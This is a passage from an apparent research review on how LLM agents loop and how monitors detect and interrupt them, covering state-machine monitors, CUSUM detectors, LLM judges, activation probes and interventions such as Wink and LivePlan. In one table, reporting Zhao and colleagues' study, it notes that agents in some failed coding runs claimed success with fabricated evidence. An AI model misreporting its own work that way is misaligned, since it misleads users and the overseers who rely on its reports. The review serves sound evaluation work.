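It also reports that larger models in a family consistently loop less, but the results for Qwen3 are mixed. Between the 4-billion-parameter model and the 30-billion one, the loop ratio fell from 36.7% to 5.7% in an online shopping task but rose from 32.0% to 37.7% on FrozenLake.

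The strongest models in the study, which date from 2025, almost never looped. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loop ratio was at most 0.2% in every environment. It still failed 57% of the shopping tasks, where its loop ratio was 0.0%, so a loop detector would have missed nearly all of those failures.

### Turning runs into a state machine

The most detailed comparison covers public collections of runs by coding, web, desktop and customer-service agents. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, condensed each collection into a small finite-state machine, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. They built it in four steps:

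1. Replace every message in a run with a short label for the activity, such as "search" or "edit". In 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, this reduced 175 different commands to seven groups. Combining the groups with message types gave 24 labels.
2. Put all the label sequences into a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their labels match.
3. Merge all the points in the tree that the same label leads to. The 24 labels give 24 states, plus one for the start.
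4. Remove any move that occurred only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of its state.

For example, a run might have the labels user, search, edit, search, execute. The tree has separate points for the two searches, but the finished machine has a single search state. The second search therefore returns the agent to a state it has already visited, so the run contains one return.

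Each state in this machine records only the type of action the agent just took, such as a search or an edit, and not what it searched for or changed. As with the rule for alternating tools, healthy rounds of editing and testing therefore count as returns.

Cho and colleagues call these returns loops and counted them separately for successful and failed runs.

| Runs | Returns per successful run | Returns per failed run | Ratio |
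|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25.3 | 54.8 | 2.17 |
| SWE-smith (coding, synthetic tasks) | 43.6 | 60.7 | 1.39 |
| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 17.1 | 21.5 | 1.26 |
| tau2-bench retail (customer service) | 20.3 | 21.0 | 1.03 |
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone apps) | 12.0 | 9.1 | 0.76 |
| AgentNet (desktop programs) | 28.1 | 21.0 | 0.75 |
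| WebArena (websites) | 9.9 | 6.4 | 0.65 |

Failed coding runs contained more returns than successful ones, but on websites, desktops and phones, successful runs contained more. A rule that flagged runs with many returns as likely failures would do worse than chance on WebArena.

Much of this is probably due to the length of the runs. Every step takes the agent either to a new state or back to an old one, so the number of returns is the length of the run minus the number of different states in it. In 44% of the failed SWE-agent runs, the agent got stuck editing, and these runs averaged 99 steps. In the rest, the agent nearly always submitted a wrong answer, after an average of 29 steps. Failed runs therefore averaged about 60 steps overall, while successful runs averaged about 31. Subtracting the returns leaves five or six different states for both failed and successful runs. On these figures,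 failed runs had more returns almost entirely because they were longer.

That calculation is rough, and the paper elsewhere gives a higher average length for these runs, but a published comparison by Cho and colleagues supports it. They used AUROC to measure how well various features predict failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On SWE-agent, the number of returns scored 0.665 and length alone scored 0.659.

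Cho and colleagues interpret the extra returns in successful WebArena runs as productive exploration, but the arithmetic suggests more simply that those runs were longer. The paper describes failed runs as longer in every dataset, but gives figures only for the two coding datasets. A web agent may need to open many pages to find an answer, and one that answers after two clicks has little chance to repeat anything. Whether returns point to success or failure would then depend on whether agents usually fail at a task by running too long or by stopping too soon.

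The state machine is more useful for showing where errors occur. A classifier that also used message length and error rate in each state scored 0.799 on held-out SWE-agent runs. Its most informative features included errors while editing and whether the agent got as far as submitting an answer.

### What the runtime monitor achieves

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that follows a run through the state machine while the agent is working. One rule raises an alarm based on how few different states the agent has visited and on the cycle rate, which reflects how much of the run so far consists of returns to earlier states. Another raises an alarm if the agent stays in the same state for at least five steps in a row.

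On SWE-agent, the monitor was barely more precise than flagging every run. Its precision was 85.9%, but 84.3% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have had a precision of 84.3%. The monitor's lift, the ratio of these two precisions, was only 1.02. Its recall was 95.5%, and it raised its alarms on average 32% of the way through a run. Its reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904, while flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

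The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the monitor, but its other figures imply one. Let $b$ be the share of runs that fail, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall. The share of successful runs that the monitor flags is then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{b\,R\,(1-P)/P}{1-b}$$

Out of 1,000 runs, 843 would fail and 157 would succeed. The monitor would flag 95.5% of the failures, or about 805. If those are 85.9% of its alarms, it would raise about 937 in total, and the other 132 would be for successful runs. By this calculation, the monitor flags about 84% of successful runs. If a program stopped every flagged run, only about 25 of the 157 successful runs would finish.

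The same calculation works for the other datasets the researchers tested the monitor on. When the failure rate isn't reported, dividing precision by lift gives it.

| Runs | Failure rate | Precision | Recall | Lift | Successful runs flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 84% | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 | 84% |
| tau2-bench airline | 60% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 | 37% |
| tau2-bench retail | 33% | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 | 65% |
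| SWE-smith | 16% | 16.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 | 100% |

Only the airline monitor clearly distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. The retail monitor flagged successful runs slightly more often than failed ones, and the SWE-smith monitor flagged every run. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the rules trigger too often on those two datasets and would need tuning for each kind of task.

A stricter threshold helps on SWE-agent. The researchers tested the cycle rate on its own at four settings. The last column again comes from the formula.

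| Alarm when cycle rate exceeds | Precision | Recall | Successful runs flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 72% |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 37% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 10% |
| 0.957 | 100.0% | 11.3% | 0% |

At the strictest setting, every alarm was correct, but the monitor missed almost nine in ten failures. It also fired later, on average 59% of the way through a run. This setting could still suit a program that stops runs automatically, because it would save some money and would not have stopped any successful run in the test. But only about 63 of the 400 held-out runs succeeded, so the true false-alarm rate could be almost 5%.

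At a threshold of 0.917, the rule caught about 39% of failures and flagged about 10% of successes. Its precision of 95.6% is a lift of only 1.13 over the 84% failure rate, but even a perfect monitor would reach only 1.19. Lift is therefore a poor way to compare monitors across datasets with different failure rates. The gap between recall and the false-alarm rate is more informative here. It is 29 percentage points for this rule and 11 for the original monitor, which makes the rule a far better detector.

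No threshold can make the cycle rate a good detector of every failure. More than half of the failed SWE-agent runs submitted a wrong answer after about 29 steps, and their average cycle rate was 0.755. The runs that got stuck editing averaged 0.924.

### Repetition after it is too late

A monitor may also detect repetition too late to save the run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents, 1,184 of which failed. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three agent programs. A language model drafted notes on each run, and two people checked the evidence and decided the final labels.

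The labels for each failed run mark the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on course (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). The runs had a median length of 27 steps. The labels rely on hindsight, so the agent might still have been able to recover after the point labelled "unrecoverable".

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after becoming unrecoverable. The table shows what the agent mainly did after that point in the other 82%.

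| Main behaviour after the run became unrecoverable | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

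Repeating the same approach was the main behaviour in 15% of the failed runs but accounted for 29% of the wasted steps, so detecting it could save a worthwhile amount of computation. Agents that repaired the wrong problem wasted even more steps. Their repairs could each be different and look reasonable, so a detector that compares calls might not flag them.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how often successful agents repeated an approach, so their figures can't show how well repetition predicts failure. Mistakes alone predict failure poorly, since 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Successful agents recovered in a median of 5 steps, while failed recovery attempts lasted 12. 92% of successful agents responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of failed agents before their runs became unrecoverable. A monitor might therefore do better to check whether an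 agent changes its approach after an error than to count its repeated steps.

### Do loops cause failure?

Looping runs could fail more often even if loops did no harm, because hard tasks might cause both looping and failure. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It loops on 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones. It also fails 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones, whether or not it loops. Across all 200 runs, 68% of looping runs fail, compared with 32% of the others. The gap in this made-up example is wider than the average gap that Chen and colleagues found.

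Comparing several attempts by the same model at the same task would remove this difference in difficulty. Jha and colleagues ran each incident three times, but they only report repetition rates across all successful runs and across all failed runs.

Another way to test whether looping causes failure is to reduce it experimentally. Chen and colleagues trained models to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the action that had repeated it. This cut the share of Qwen3-8B runs with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the share of solved tasks rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. If loops had caused the whole 17-point difference in this model's failure rate between runs with and without loops, success should have risen by about 9 points.

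That is evidence against a large causal effect in this model, but the training changed more than the loops. The average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.7, so stopping too early may have offset any gain from looping less. On Qwen3-32B, the same method reduced looping from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops may have done more harm there, or the training may have improved the larger model's choices in other ways.

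*Stop Going in Circles* tested a program that left the model unchanged but replaced any action that would have counted as a repeat with Jev's next-best choice. In the map tasks, this reduced repeated steps from 5,462 to 42 and raised success from 39% to 62%. Repetition therefore caused some of the failures by using up actions that could have solved the task. But 38 of the 100 tasks still failed with almost no repetition left, so most of the original 61 failures must have had another cause as well.

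The harm also depends on the step cap. Six wasted calls can ruin a run with a cap of 20, but under a cap of 500 they may only make the run cost more money. A monitor that stops hopeless runs only needs repetition to predict failure reliably, whether or not repetition causes the failure. A monitor that breaks loops to rescue runs will help only if the agent has something better to do next.

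## Do monitoring models catch loops reliably?

The simplest way to detect a loop is to count repeated calls. A monitor can also learn what healthy runs look like, use a language model to read the trajectory, or examine the activity inside the model that drives the agent. Any of these three methods might catch reworded searches that a repeat rule misses, or avoid flagging an agent that is only waiting for a server. Published tests support some of this, but many of them use loops that researchers created on purpose.

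### A monitor that learns from healthy runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a statistical monitor that needs no examples of failure. It learns to predict the next step of a healthy run and raises an alarm when an agent's steps keep differing from its predictions.

The program first turns each step into a list of numbers, 43 in the basic version. Thirty-two encode the step's text, four measure the model's uncertainty about its words, and the rest record details such as the type of action, how long it took and whether it caused an error.

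An echo-state network then predicts the next list. Its internal connections are random and never change, so the program fits only a final layer that turns the network's state into a prediction. Fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network. The surprise at step $t$, written $q_t$, is the largest squared prediction error in the list, scaled by the errors typical of healthy runs and averaged over several networks.

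A single surprising step is weak evidence of trouble. The monitor therefore adds up surprise over time, using a method from the 1950s called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z(q_t) - \kappa), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The term $z$ is the surprise, rescaled so that an average healthy step scores about zero, and $\kappa$ is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds 3. A single step with a rescaled surprise of 1.5 raises the sum from 0 to 1, and two average steps bring it back to 0. Four steps of 1.5 in a row raise the sum from 0 to 4 and set off the alarm, though no single one would on its own.

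The monitor keeps separate sums for the text, the uncertainty and the actions, and uses the highest. Dubey sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of healthy runs, usually 5%, would exceed it.

This method can detect loops even though each round resembles the last and should be easy to predict. This is probably because the network learned from runs in which agents moved on to new steps, so it keeps predicting a change that doesn't happen.

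### How well it catches injected loops

Dubey tested the monitor on nine collections of real agent runs with injected failures. It caught between 48% and 100% of the loops, depending on the collection, but only 0% to 20% of the cases where an agent received the wrong document.

The injected loops may have been easier to catch than natural ones. Dubey also wrote a simple check that tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. The check doesn't look for repetition, but it flagged 44% of the injected loops and none of 1,825 healthy runs, so many of the loops contained a visibly abnormal tool result. By contrast, every search in the server-counting run described earlier returned an ordinary result.

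The monitor can also raise more false alarms than intended. In a separate comparison on 120 runs, it flagged 11 of the 63 healthy runs (17%) and caught 54% of the failures. Simple checks that recomputed the agent's totals from its tool results caught 60% of the same failures with no false alarms.

The monitor's calibration doesn't carry over to other models. Dubey fitted the monitor to healthy runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same tasks and tools. The AUROC was 0.527, about the same as guessing, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it to healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Refitting takes seconds, but a developer who changes the model first has to collect new runs, and someone has to confirm that they are healthy.

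The monitor also needs time to accumulate evidence. Dubey compared it with a memoryless method that only measures how unusual each step is. Across 1,002 runs with injected failures, the monitor caught 9 percentage points more of the failures than this method when at most three steps followed the start of the failure, and 40 points more when nine or more steps did.

On AFTraj-2K, a public set of runs that Dubey did not create, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the point where they went wrong. When at least nine steps remained after that point, the monitor caught 50.9%. It should catch loops more often than most other failures, because a looping agent usually keeps going.

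Dubey also looked for natural failures by running agents 30 times at a setting that made their output more random. Of the 11 runs that failed, seven ended without an answer and four contained invented or unsupported content, so the experiment did not test the monitor on a natural loop.

### Rolling back a failed run

Dubey's program can also try to repair a run by returning the agent to the last step where it gathered facts and letting the model continue from there with new calls. The main test used 55 runs that had reached a wrong answer. The simple checks, rather than the statistical monitor, had flagged nearly all of them.

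Rolling back and retrying corrected 16% of these runs. Naming the failed check raised this to 45%. Adding the actual values to the message corrected only 36%, although 26 of the 55 messages then contained the correct total. Dubey compared five kinds of message with a plain retry, and only naming the failed check was clearly better after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Naming the check raised success across all 120 runs from 52% to 73%.

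The same approach did not repair loops, because the injected fault was in the tool and a second attempt got the same broken result. The alarm did save steps in one test, where all five looping runs ended at step 10 instead of step 30.

### Judges that read the run

An LLM judge doesn't need to be trained on healthy runs, but each check requires a model call. Dubey's monitor takes well under a millisecond per step.

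Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 different prompts. It detected 54.8% of failures and flagged 5.2% of healthy runs. These rates combine several kinds of failure, so they are a poor guide to how well it detects loops. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases in which the agent's information had been corrupted.

A program could save money by calling the judge only when the cheap monitor flags a possible failure. Dubey simulated this, first assuming a judge that detected 90% of failures. The combination caught 82% as many failures as a judge that checked every step. With the judge's measured rates, it caught 43% as many, though it still needed only 6% of the calls.

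*Diagnosing with Insights* gave judges a harder task. Bi and colleagues took successful runs from three agent programs and injected one failure into each. The ten kinds of failure included loops, premature endings and badly formed tool calls. After checking the results by hand, they had a collection of 303 failed runs called AgentErrata.

GPT-5.1 named the right failure type in 18.15% of cases when it read each run in one pass with a list of the possible types. Guessing among ten equally common types would be right 10% of the time. The researchers' own system, AgentScope, summarises each step, checks separately for each type of failure, and then chooses the failure that best explains the outcome. It reached 45.87% with the same model.

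Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Under its definition, an answer is correct if any of the types a system names is right, which favours systems that name several.

Bi and colleagues report how long the loop check takes but not how often it is right. AgentErrata contains only failed runs, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. A judge could also detect a loop but still score zero because it labelled something else as the main cause of the failure.

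One naturally occurring example in the paper illustrates that difficulty. A web agent kept clicking on the same page and getting an identical view. The system's own log recorded that it was in a loop, and a coordinating agent gave it new instructions, but the web agent continued until an unrelated error ended the run. The dataset's human annotators had marked an earlier, incomplete search as the mistake, so a judge that pointed to the loop would have been scored as wrong.

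### Comparing each fault with a clean run

A judge can have high recall because it flags almost everything. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested for this with a simulated customer-support desk. A fixed script handled each request correctly, and a program then changed one step to create a faulty copy, so every faulty run had a matching clean one. The test set contained 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

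One of the six faults closely resembles a small loop. The agent looks up the customer's order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The fault doesn't change the agent's final message to the customer.

Mohammadi measured each judge's paired discrimination:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}(\tau_i) - \hat{y}(\tau_i^{0})\right)$$

$\tau_i$ is a faulty run, $\tau_i^0$ is the clean run it came from, and $\hat{y}$ is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't. A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean one, and 0 if it flags both equally often, regardless of its recall.

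A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was given only the request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. Because the text was the same for the faulty and the clean run in each pair, the model flagged both or neither, and its paired discrimination was exactly zero for each of these types.

When the same model read all the steps and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all of these faults, including all 50 repeated lookups, and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs contained a fault, as few as 55% of the runs it flagged might actually contain one.

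In a further test, the model read all the steps but had instructions to judge only the reply, and it flagged just 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. A developer who wants a judge to catch loops should therefore explicitly ask it to check the steps.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge with the same step-by-step instructions flagged 397 of all 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero. The test covered only one small model and one prompt, so it isn't clear whether the model's size was the problem.

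Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests itself. A set of rules found nothing wrong with 47 of these runs. The step-checking judge flagged four of those 47, and each of the four contained a repeated call. These flags may not be false alarms, because the rules could not detect an unnecessary lookup.

### Natural loops on the web

The strongest evidence on natural loops comes from web agents. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models. Experts reviewed each run and recorded whether the agent had "looped through a sequence of actions" without getting closer to the goal. LLM judges then answered nearly the same question about the 1,106 runs in the test set. They read the agent's actions and reasoning, along with either a screenshot of the final page or its text structure.

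The published figures imply how many runs looped, because each recall must be a whole number of runs divided by that total. The recalls for the five groups of tasks fit 584 looping runs, or 53% of the test set. The last column of the table uses this number to estimate each judge's false-alarm rate for loops.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Runs without a loop flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
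| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 96.9% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.8% | 94.9% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 | 80.1% | 91.6% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 72.6% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.6% | 46.4% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, with screenshot | 92.3% | 18.5% | 2% |

The best judges missed very few loops but wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the runs without loops. Their precision looks good because more than half of the runs looped. If only 5% of runs looped and GPT-4o's miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 16%.

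Other material in the prompt can greatly reduce a monitoring model's recall. GPT-4o mini's recall was 59.1% when it was given only the list of actions and reasoning, but 18.5% when it was also given a screenshot of the final page, even though the list still contained the same evidence of a loop.

Judges were better at recognising loops than at deciding whether the agent had succeeded, where none reached 70% precision. One reason may be that repetition is visible in the list of actions, while judging success can depend on a detail of the final page.

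More recent models give similar results. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 of these runs and reported F1 scores between 84% and 90% for loops. Kev-4B, a small judge model that returns a probability without writing out its reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.930 for loops.

Both tests have two limits. First, the judges read complete runs, which is easier than deciding at step 10 whether a second attempt is reasonable. Second, Lù and colleagues reported 89.3% agreement between experts on whether a run succeeded, but gave no figure for loops, so some of the apparent false alarms may be cases that a second expert would have called a loop.

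### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while generating text. It requires no extra model call, but the developer needs access to the model's internals.

*The cognitive companion* tested a probe on Gemma 4 E4B, one of Google's small open models. After each step, the program takes the model's internal values at layer 28 of 42 and averages them over the last ten tokens. This gives a list $\phi$ of 2,560 numbers. The probe then calculates the probability that the model's reasoning has gone wrong:

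$$P(\text{degraded}) = \sigma(w \cdot \phi + b)$$

$w$ and $b$ are fitted weights, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The probe's AUROC was 0.840, but it came from only 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. A standard approximation for a sample of this size gives a range for the AUROC of about 0.67 to 1. The researchers also chose the best-scoring of four layers, which tends to inflate the result. The other three scored between 0.720 and 0.780. A second session produced only three degraded examples, too few to calculate a valid score.

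The labels are another weakness. The researchers had Gemma itself, rather than people, label the reasoning as looping, drifting, stuck or on track, and counted the first three together as degraded. At best, the probe learned to predict Gemma's labels, and its score doesn't show whether it can tell a loop from drift.

The tests also did not involve loops as this report defines them. The model called no tools and reasoned in six steps about subjects such as the liar paradox and the design of a startup. The program gave the model advice whenever the probe's estimate passed 0.55. Average quality scores, which Gemma assigned, rose by amounts that varied widely between tasks.

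### Recognising a loop and predicting failure

Many monitors predict whether a run will fail, which is different from recognising a loop. Their scores can be misleading because, as the previous section noted, some tasks are harder than others.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs, and gives every attempt at the second task a higher risk, gets an AUROC of 0.900 across all 20 runs. But it can't separate failed attempts from successful ones at the same task, so its AUROC within each task is 0.5.

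Several monitors were tested by comparing successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Their within-task scores were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55 in the first few steps. A rebuilt version of the state-machine monitor described in the previous section scored 0.507 after one turn.

On OpenHands coding runs, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.55 during the first thirty steps, even when runs of different tasks were compared. Later in the runs, its AUROC reached 0.55 to 0.57 within tasks.

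Probes trained on the internal activations of two open models did no better. Each model had attempted 500 coding tasks ten times, and the probes were trained on activations from replays of those runs after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. Across different tasks, a baseline that used only the length of the run so far beat the best probe.

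Failures were easier to predict in weaker models. In one collection of runs by 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

These results show that a monitor needs to be very good before it is worth using to stop runs early. In one set of replayed runs with a fixed token budget, stopping runs after five turns solved more tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC was about 0.84 or higher. With a smaller budget, the threshold was about 0.93. The results don't show that monitors miss loops, because many of the failures probably involved no loop, and an agent five steps into a task may not have started one yet.

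### Oscillation between methods

Tests on natural oscillation are much rarer. Kumar and colleagues reviewed the six desktop runs in their study that failed at the step cap, and found that the agent was looping in four of them. In three of these, it kept reopening the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps while switching between the program's menus, macros and scripts. In the fourth, it typed the same piece of code five times. In the other two runs, the agent was still trying new things when it ran out of steps.

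Kumar and colleagues also tried a simple rule on 15 long runs that they had reviewed by hand. It flagged a run when three conditions held:

- The same sequence of three actions appeared at least three times.
- The appearances were spread over more than 40 steps.
- No more than 8 of the last 20 actions were new.

The rule agreed with the reviewers on 12 of the 15 runs. It wrongly flagged useful repetitive work, such as formatting the cells of a table one at a time. It also missed agents that moved from one wrong approach to another without repeating a sequence. An LLM judge could in principle get both kinds of case right, because it can take each action's purpose into account.

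A count of repeated actions can catch a simple oscillation. In *Stop Going in Circles*, an agent that alternates between two actions can trigger the rule once for each action if it keeps returning to the same two states. None of the judges or probes discussed here has a separate published score for oscillation. The experts' definition of looping in *AgentRewardBench* would include an agent that goes back and forth without progress, so the benchmark's 584 looping runs probably include some oscillation.

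### What a monitor adds to a repeat rule

The exact-match rule of Chen and colleagues takes almost no compute and catches every exact repeat by definition, so a monitoring model can't find more of them. A monitor could still improve precision by ignoring repeats from an agent that is waiting for a job to finish.

To show that a monitor improves on a repeat rule, researchers would have to run both on the same labelled runs. None of the monitor tests above reports this comparison for loops. The table shows what a repeat rule would probably have done in each test.

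| Test | Monitor's result | A repeat rule on the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| Injected loops (Dubey) | Caught 48% to 100% | Unknown |
| Repeated order lookups (Mohammadi) | Step-checking judge caught all 50 and flagged no clean runs | Almost certainly the same |
| Natural loops on the web (Lù and colleagues) | GPT-4o caught 97% and flagged about 26% of other runs | Would miss reworded or varied loops, but their share is unknown |
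| Reasoning without tools (*The cognitive companion*) | Probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for loops, drift and stuck states together | Could compare only the wording, since there were no tool calls |

In Mohammadi's test, the agent's second lookup is for an order it has already retrieved. The clean script never uses the same tool twice, so even a rule that compared only tool names would tell the two scripts apart.

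The web runs are the most promising case for a judge. Agents can click on different links or reword a search without getting anywhere, and experts labelled the runs by lack of progress rather than matching text. GPT-4o's high recall suggests it caught many such loops. But if most of the 584 looping runs also contained an exact repeat, a simple rule might have found nearly as many with fewer false alarms.

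The evidence that monitoring models improve on repeat rules is stronger for failures that involve no repetition. Dubey's judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal, which a repeat rule cannot detect. For loops, the comparison is still missing, but a researcher could make it without running any new agents by applying Chen and colleagues' rule to the labelled runs that Lù and colleagues have released.

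## Does stepping in help a stuck agent?

An alarm is useful only if acting on it leads to a better result than leaving the agent alone. The program can warn the agent, block its next action, ask a stronger model for help or end the run.

### Reminding the agent

The simplest way to step in is to send the agent a message. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that carries out a genetics analysis in 16 steps, using an open 30-billion-parameter model. The model often repeated a tool call instead of ending a step. When the program detects repeated identical calls, it tells the model to stop using tools and write its closing summary.

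The program sent this reminder 14 times, and the loop ended in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached its limit of 200 calls. In four of the 12 cases where the loop ended, the step still failed. Telling an agent to stop can help if it has finished its work without noticing, which seems to have happened often here, but it wouldn't help an agent that is still looking for a fix. Guo and colleagues switched the reminder off only in tests with simulated models, so some of the 12 real loops might have ended without it.

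Meta uses a more general monitor, Wink, on coding agents that serve thousands of its developers. At fixed intervals, a model reads the run so far while the agent keeps working. If it finds a loop, a failed tool call or a departure from the user's instructions, Wink adds advice to the agent's prompt. Meta's classifiers found loops in 5.2% of 42,920 runs from before it introduced Wink.

*Wink* reports that agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of runs with several. For loops, the rates were 94.3% and 73.8%. An LLM judge counted an agent as recovered if it made progress and the problem didn't return within 15 steps. The single-intervention rates overstate how well one intervention works, because a run usually gets a second only if the first fails. Across both groups, agents recovered from about 80% of loops. Some would have recovered without help, since advice sometimes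 arrived after the agent had already recovered.

Meta also ran a live test, which is better evidence because it used real work and a proper comparison group. For 15 days, Meta switched the monitor on for half of the traffic. Tool calls failed 5.07% of the time with the monitor and 5.29% without it. Sessions with the monitor used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These effects are small, and the test didn't measure how many tasks the agents completed. It also has no separate result for loops.

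Agents can also ignore advice, as they did in 37% of the failed recoveries that Meta's researchers reviewed. Advice had mixed effects in *The cognitive companion* too. Dubey tested rollbacks, which repaired some wrong answers but no loops.

### Blocking an action and asking for advice

A program has more control if it checks each action before running it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, present LivePlan, which does this for agents that fix reported software problems. It works as follows:

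1. The agent proposes a thought and an action, and the program holds the action back.
2. The monitor provisionally adds both to a graph. Each distinct thought or action is a node, and arrows show the order of events, so going back to an earlier action creates a cycle. The monitor also records the phase of work: finding the bug, reproducing it, editing the code or checking the fix.
3. Fixed rules check these records. Repeated cycles count as oscillation, a single return as a repeated action, and a long stretch in one phase (the threshold is seven steps) as stagnation. Skipping a phase, such as submitting a fix without checking it, is a plan violation.
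4. If no rule fires, the program runs the action. Otherwise it selects a standard message for the problem. If at least five steps have passed since the last call to an advisor model, it asks that model for one next step and uses the reply instead.
5. For oscillation or a plan violation, the program discards the action and gives the agent the advice. For the milder problems, it runs the action and then adds the advice. After five blocks in a row it lets the next action through, so that the monitor can't stall the run.

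LivePlan doesn't ask the advisor whether anything is wrong, because a model that has to give corrective advice may invent a problem to correct.

One task involved a bug in Ansible, an open-source automation tool. Without the monitor, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete fix, got stuck creating and running test scripts, and failed at step 55. With LivePlan, the stagnation rule fired at step 22. The advisor recommended leaving the tests and inspecting the main logic, and the agent submitted a correct fix at step 33.

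The table gives the share of Python tasks solved on SWE-bench Pro, with the average cost per task in brackets. The advisor was GPT-5.2-Codex for DeepSeek and Gemini, and MiniMax-M3 for MiniMax.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 21.76% ($0.05) | 13.17% ($0.78) | 52.5% ($0.24) |
| Restart with a new plan based on an earlier run | 18.79% ($0.23) | 18.18% ($1.16) | 50.38% ($0.34) |
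| LivePlan's rules with standard messages only | 25.00% ($0.11) | 18.94% ($0.98) | 54.17% ($0.23) |
| Advisor every five steps | 28.79% ($0.12) | 26.14% ($0.84) | 54.54% ($0.32) |
| LivePlan | 34.09% ($0.15) | 28.41% ($1.04) | 57.95% ($0.24) |

LivePlan solved the most tasks with each of the three models. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier set, it raised the success rate by 11.2, 10.6 and 5.0 percentage points.

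Loop detection alone can't account for LivePlan's gains. LivePlan found oscillation in 95.5% of DeepSeek's runs on SWE-bench Pro, but it also found plan violations in 80.7%. Blocking those violations may explain why DeepSeek's runs grew from 16 to 30 steps on average. MiniMax oscillated in only 10.3% of its runs and still gained 5.45 points. Liu and colleagues didn't test a version with only the oscillation rules, which would be needed to separate these effects.

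The monitor also isn't very selective. It called the advisor in 93.9% of DeepSeek's runs, compared with 99.6% for the version that called it every five steps. Any advantage over a timer must therefore come mostly from when the agent gets advice, or from blocking its action.

That advantage shrinks when luck plays a smaller part. Liu and colleagues ran the agents twice without a monitor and kept only the tasks with the same outcome both times, 80% to 88% of the total. On these tasks, LivePlan improved on no monitor by 7.2 points for DeepSeek, 9.9 for Gemini and 3.4 for MiniMax. It solved seven more tasks than the timed advisor with DeepSeek, one more with Gemini and five more with MiniMax. The standard messages alone gained one task for DeepSeek and none for MiniMax, so detecting the problem helped these two models very little without a stronger model's advice.

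### Choosing when to check

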